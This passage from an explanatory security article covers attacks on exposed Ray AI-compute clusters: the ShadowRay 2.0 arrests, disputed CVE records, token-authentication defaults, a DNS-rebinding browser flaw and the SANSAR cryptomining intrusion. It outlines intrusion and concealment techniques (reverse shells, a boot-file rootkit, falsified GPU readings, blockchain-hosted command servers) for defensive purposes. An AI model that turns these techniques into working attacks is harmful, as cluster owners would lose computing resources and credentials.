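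A court denied bail to the 21-year-old, and the older man's lawyer reportedly did not ask for it. Both were to stay in custody until a hearing on 18 September 2026, the latest court date in the published coverage. The charges were still unproven at that point.

The arrests do not establish who ran ShadowRay 2.0. In the police press conference transcript, ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), the officials discuss the supply-chain attacks but never mention Ray. Their investigations began in April 2026, after security companies reported the malicious code. Police seized about 100 terabytes of data from one address and had not finished examining it. If the suspects took part in the Ray break-ins, that data could contain the account records and scripts needed to show it.

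## Why the problem persisted after 2024: scans, vulnerability records and Ray's releases

A cluster whose dashboard is open to the internet remains vulnerable even after suspects are arrested. When Oligo published its second report in November 2025, even the newest version of Ray still ran jobs for anyone who could reach it. Bishop Fox had told Anyscale about the missing access check more than two years earlier.

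### How many servers were exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, and "over 200,000" elsewhere in the same report. Their charts come from Shodan, a search engine that scans internet addresses and records which services respond. A response means only that something resembling Ray is listening at that address, which could be an open cluster, a cluster behind a login page or a honeypot (a decoy that researchers set up to attract and record attacks). Oligo acknowledged that some were honeypots but did not estimate how many.

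The growth figures are inconsistent. Oligo wrote that it had seen only a few thousand exposed servers in 2024, yet one of its captions calls the rise to more than 200,000 a "10x increase", which would require a starting count of about 20,000. The increase would be almost seventyfold from 3,000, and more than 600-fold from the 315 hosts that Censys counted in March 2024. Censys and Shodan identify services differently, so their counts are not directly comparable. Even so, decoys or a change in how the scans identified Ray probably explain part of the jump.

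The total includes decoys and is not a count of victims. Another of Oligo's captions could mislead readers on this point by calling the servers "vulnerable instances". A count of only the real clusters that accept a job from a stranger would be more useful, but Oligo did not publish one.

### Whose job it was to close the door

Anyscale still held that operators must keep Ray on a closed network. According to Ray's security guidance, the software does not isolate developers who share a cluster, so teams that need protection from each other should run separate clusters. A login check would not isolate them either, since anyone who passed it could still run any code. On this view, the break-ins resulted from operators' configuration mistakes, and Ray should not have a vulnerability record for them.

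Oligo accepts that Ray's design is safe on a trusted network. But it objects that many operators don't provide one, and that the dispute over the flaw left them without a fixed version to install.

Anyscale is right that a password is no substitute for a closed network. But its rule that Ray run only on a closed network required every operator to get every network setting right, while Ray's own Docker example made the dashboard listen on all interfaces. Anyscale also used authentication on the clusters it hosted itself, so it knew this was practical. When the company finally added authentication to the free version, Saglam (2025) conceded in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that relying on network access alone was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

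Companies that supply computing platforms can also help secure Ray. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform provides a "controlled network environment" for Ray by default. This follows Anyscale's advice without relying on each engineer to read it, but it helps only Red Hat's customers.

### What the dispute did to scanners

Many companies find vulnerable software by matching version numbers. A scanner lists the packages installed on a machine and looks them up in a database of known flaws. If a version falls within an affected range, the scanner raises an alert and usually names a version that fixes the problem. The alert disappears once the team installs that version.

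This routine works badly for CVE-2023-48022 because a cluster's danger depends on its network and settings, which a version number does not reveal. The databases also differ on which versions to flag. OSV's entry and the data that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to the official CVE record both name only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the two versions Bishop Fox tested. If the hospital group ran version 2.40, a scanner using either list would raise no alert, although the cluster would still run a stranger's job.

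For almost two years, GitHub's separate advisory gave scanners nothing to match. A copy from August 2025, cert.dk's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023), has an empty list of affected packages. GitHub reviewed the advisory on 30 September 2025. The current version, reproduced in OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), covers every release up to 2.49.2, probably the newest at the time of the review. A team could therefore clear the alert by upgrading from 2.49.2 to 2.53.0, which leaves the dashboard just as open unless someone changes a setting. GitLab's advisory database uses the same range, with a note that no solution is available yet.

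Security teams also use official lists to decide which flaws to deal with first. US federal agencies must act on flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue by set deadlines. CVE-2023-48022 was not in the catalogue in May 2026, according to a copy of its OpenCVE entry from that month. This may be because CISA normally lists a flaw only if there is a clear way to fix it. The OpenCVE entry also gives the flaw a score of 92.2% on EPSS, a model that estimates the chance of attackers using a flaw within the next 30 days. CISA's own assessment in the CVE record still rates exploitation as "poc", meaning that demonstration code exists. The assessment dates from 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo disclosed seven months of attacks.

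### Token authentication, first off and then on

Anyscale added a built-in access check to Ray in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. The owner creates a secret string of characters, called a token, and copies it to every machine in the cluster and every computer that sends work to the cluster. With the check on, Ray rejects any request without the token. An intruder who found the hospital's dashboard would then need to steal the token before submitting a job. Anyscale announced the feature three days after Oligo's report, but it covers so many parts of Ray that work on it must have begun before the report.

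The feature was off by default, but the announcement misleadingly suggested that it was on. Saglam wrote that it would ship "as an opt-out", which normally means that a feature is on until someone turns it off. Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026, and three months later Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, called the feature "currently opt-in". An administrator who relied on the announcement could have upgraded to 2.52.0 and assumed that the dashboard was protected.

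On the day Ray 2.52.0 came out, the security company VulnCheck registered the "off" setting as a new flaw, CVE-2025-34351. It withdrew the record on 2 December at the request of MITRE, which oversees part of the CVE system. According to NVD, the record did not describe a valid vulnerability under Ray's security model. A later edit added that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The result is hard to defend in principle, because that older record covers much the same behaviour and remains in force, marked as disputed. Miggo, another security company, was still showing the withdrawn record's original description in March 2026.

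NVD shows that MITRE amended the older record on 17 December 2025 to add that users of 2.52.0 and later "can choose to use token authentication". The record still includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant".

Anyscale then changed the default in stages. Turning the check on everywhere at once would have stopped machines without the right token from joining existing clusters or sending them jobs. Ray's documentation tells owners to distribute tokens before they upgrade to 2.61.

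| Ray version | Release date | What happens if the owner changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Before 26 November 2025 | Ray has no token check |
| 2.52.0 to 2.58 | From 26 November 2025 | The check is off |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | From 2 October 2026 | The check is on when a program starts a new cluster on its own machine. A head node started separately uses it only if a token already exists |
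| 2.61 | Not released by 29 November 2026 | The check is on for every cluster, and a head node without a token will not start |

Even after the 2.59 change, Ray only logs a warning and runs without authentication if an engineer starts the head node with the usual start command and has never created a token. This gap matters for clusters like the hospital's. Version 2.61 will close it, although Ray's development documentation says owners will still be able to turn the check off. On 29 November 2026, the newest release on PyPI, where most Python users get Ray, was 2.60.1.

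Many users will take longer to get the new default. Download statistics on pepy.tech's *ray* page from shortly after the release of 2.59.0 show that the eight most downloaded versions of the previous quarter account for just over half of all downloads. They range from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0, so all of them have the check but leave it off. The figures are too early to measure the uptake of 2.59, and they include repeated downloads by automated test systems. But 2.55.1 had nearly twice as many downloads as the much newer 2.58.0, which suggests that many teams stay on older versions.

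### The browser flaw on the US list

On 17 August 2026, CISA added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its catalogue. The flaw lets an attacker reach a private copy of Ray, such as one on a developer's laptop, through the developer's web browser.

Ray tried to block web pages from submitting jobs by rejecting any request whose browser label began with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels normally do. Saglam explains that a page can change this label in Firefox and Safari, though not in Chrome. The attacker also has to get around a browser rule that stops one site from reading or controlling another, and does this through DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name first leads to the attacker's server and then to the developer's own machine, so the browser treats both as the same site. Opening a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, could therefore run the attacker's code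 on the developer's machine without a click.

Version 2.52.0 fixed this flaw. CISA gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it, one of the shortest deadlines it sets, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam accepted the listing as accurate and told users of older versions that "upgrading is the entire remediation". Upgrading does fix the browser flaw, but it doesn't fix the weakness behind ShadowRay 2.0, and a team could easily confuse the two. If the hospital had upgraded to 2.52.0 to meet CISA's deadline and changed nothing else, a malicious web page could no longer have used this route, but a stranger could still have sent jobs straight to its exposed dashboard.

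Ray 2.54.0 is a better minimum version than 2.52.0 because it fixed a related flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes the flaw, which affects 2.53.0 and earlier. Those versions blocked web pages from submitting jobs but not from deleting them. A malicious page could also shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that runs finished models for users.

### SANSAR: an intrusion in October 2026

Criminals were still breaking in through Ray about a year after Oligo's second report. In late October 2026, Elastic Security Labs, the software company Elastic's research team, observed an intrusion through an exposed Ray job agent, a process that runs submitted jobs. The Hacker News reported the findings on 16 November. The intruder first submitted jobs that listed the machine's GPUs and sent the list to an outside server. Another job opened a reverse shell, which the intruder used to add a login key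 and later install SANSAR, a set of tools for managing miners.

SANSAR was better hidden than the malware Oligo had described. The intruder installed a rootkit in the machine's boot files so that the rootkit could load again after a restart. Altered NVIDIA software hid GPU use and replaced the temperature and power readings with plausible random numbers. One of the backdoors looked up its server's address in a contract on the Ethereum blockchain, which no hosting company can delete the way GitLab could delete ironern440's project.

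Elastic tracks the intruder as REF3364. The intrusion shows that attackers could still get in through an exposed Ray service, but a single case can't show how common such attacks were by then.

### What an operator should check

The hospital's engineers should first check whether outsiders can reach the cluster. They should test from a connection outside their own network and include the ports for the dashboard, Ray Client and the job agents. They should also search configuration files, container images and deployment templates for settings that make the dashboard listen on all interfaces. Laptops need the same check, because a dashboard hidden from the internet may still be open to everyone on an office or home network.

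Finding every copy of Ray can be difficult. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* points out that Ray often arrives as a Python package inside an AI project, so it may not appear on a company's list of applications. Saglam suggests checking old notebook environments, automated test systems and files that specify which version a project uses. Any copy older than 2.54.0 needs an upgrade.

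A cluster's Ray version doesn't show whether authentication is on. Engineers should check the setting on every node, then send the dashboard a harmless request without a token and confirm that Ray refuses it. A cluster on Ray 2.59 or 2.60 needs this test as much as an older one, because its head node may have started without a token.

Ray sends tokens as readable text over plain HTTP, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy them. Ray's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel, a private network or a proxy that encrypts the connection. Tokens do not expire, so a stolen one works until the owner restarts the cluster with a new token.

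If the dashboard was ever open to the internet, the owner should assume that someone may have used it. Upgrading Ray does not remove scheduled tasks, login keys or disguised services that intruders installed elsewhere on the machine. Unfamiliar jobs in Ray's history can be signs of an intrusion, as can rules blocking mining pools that the owner did not add. The owner should save the job history before rebuilding the machine. GPU readings from a suspect machine are not reliable after SANSAR, so it is safer to compare them with power use measured outside the machine.

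A cluster with any of these signs needs new machines built from a clean image, not one copied from the infected cluster. The owner should also replace every password, cloud key and token that the old machines could read, because an intruder who copied them can keep using them after the cluster is gone.
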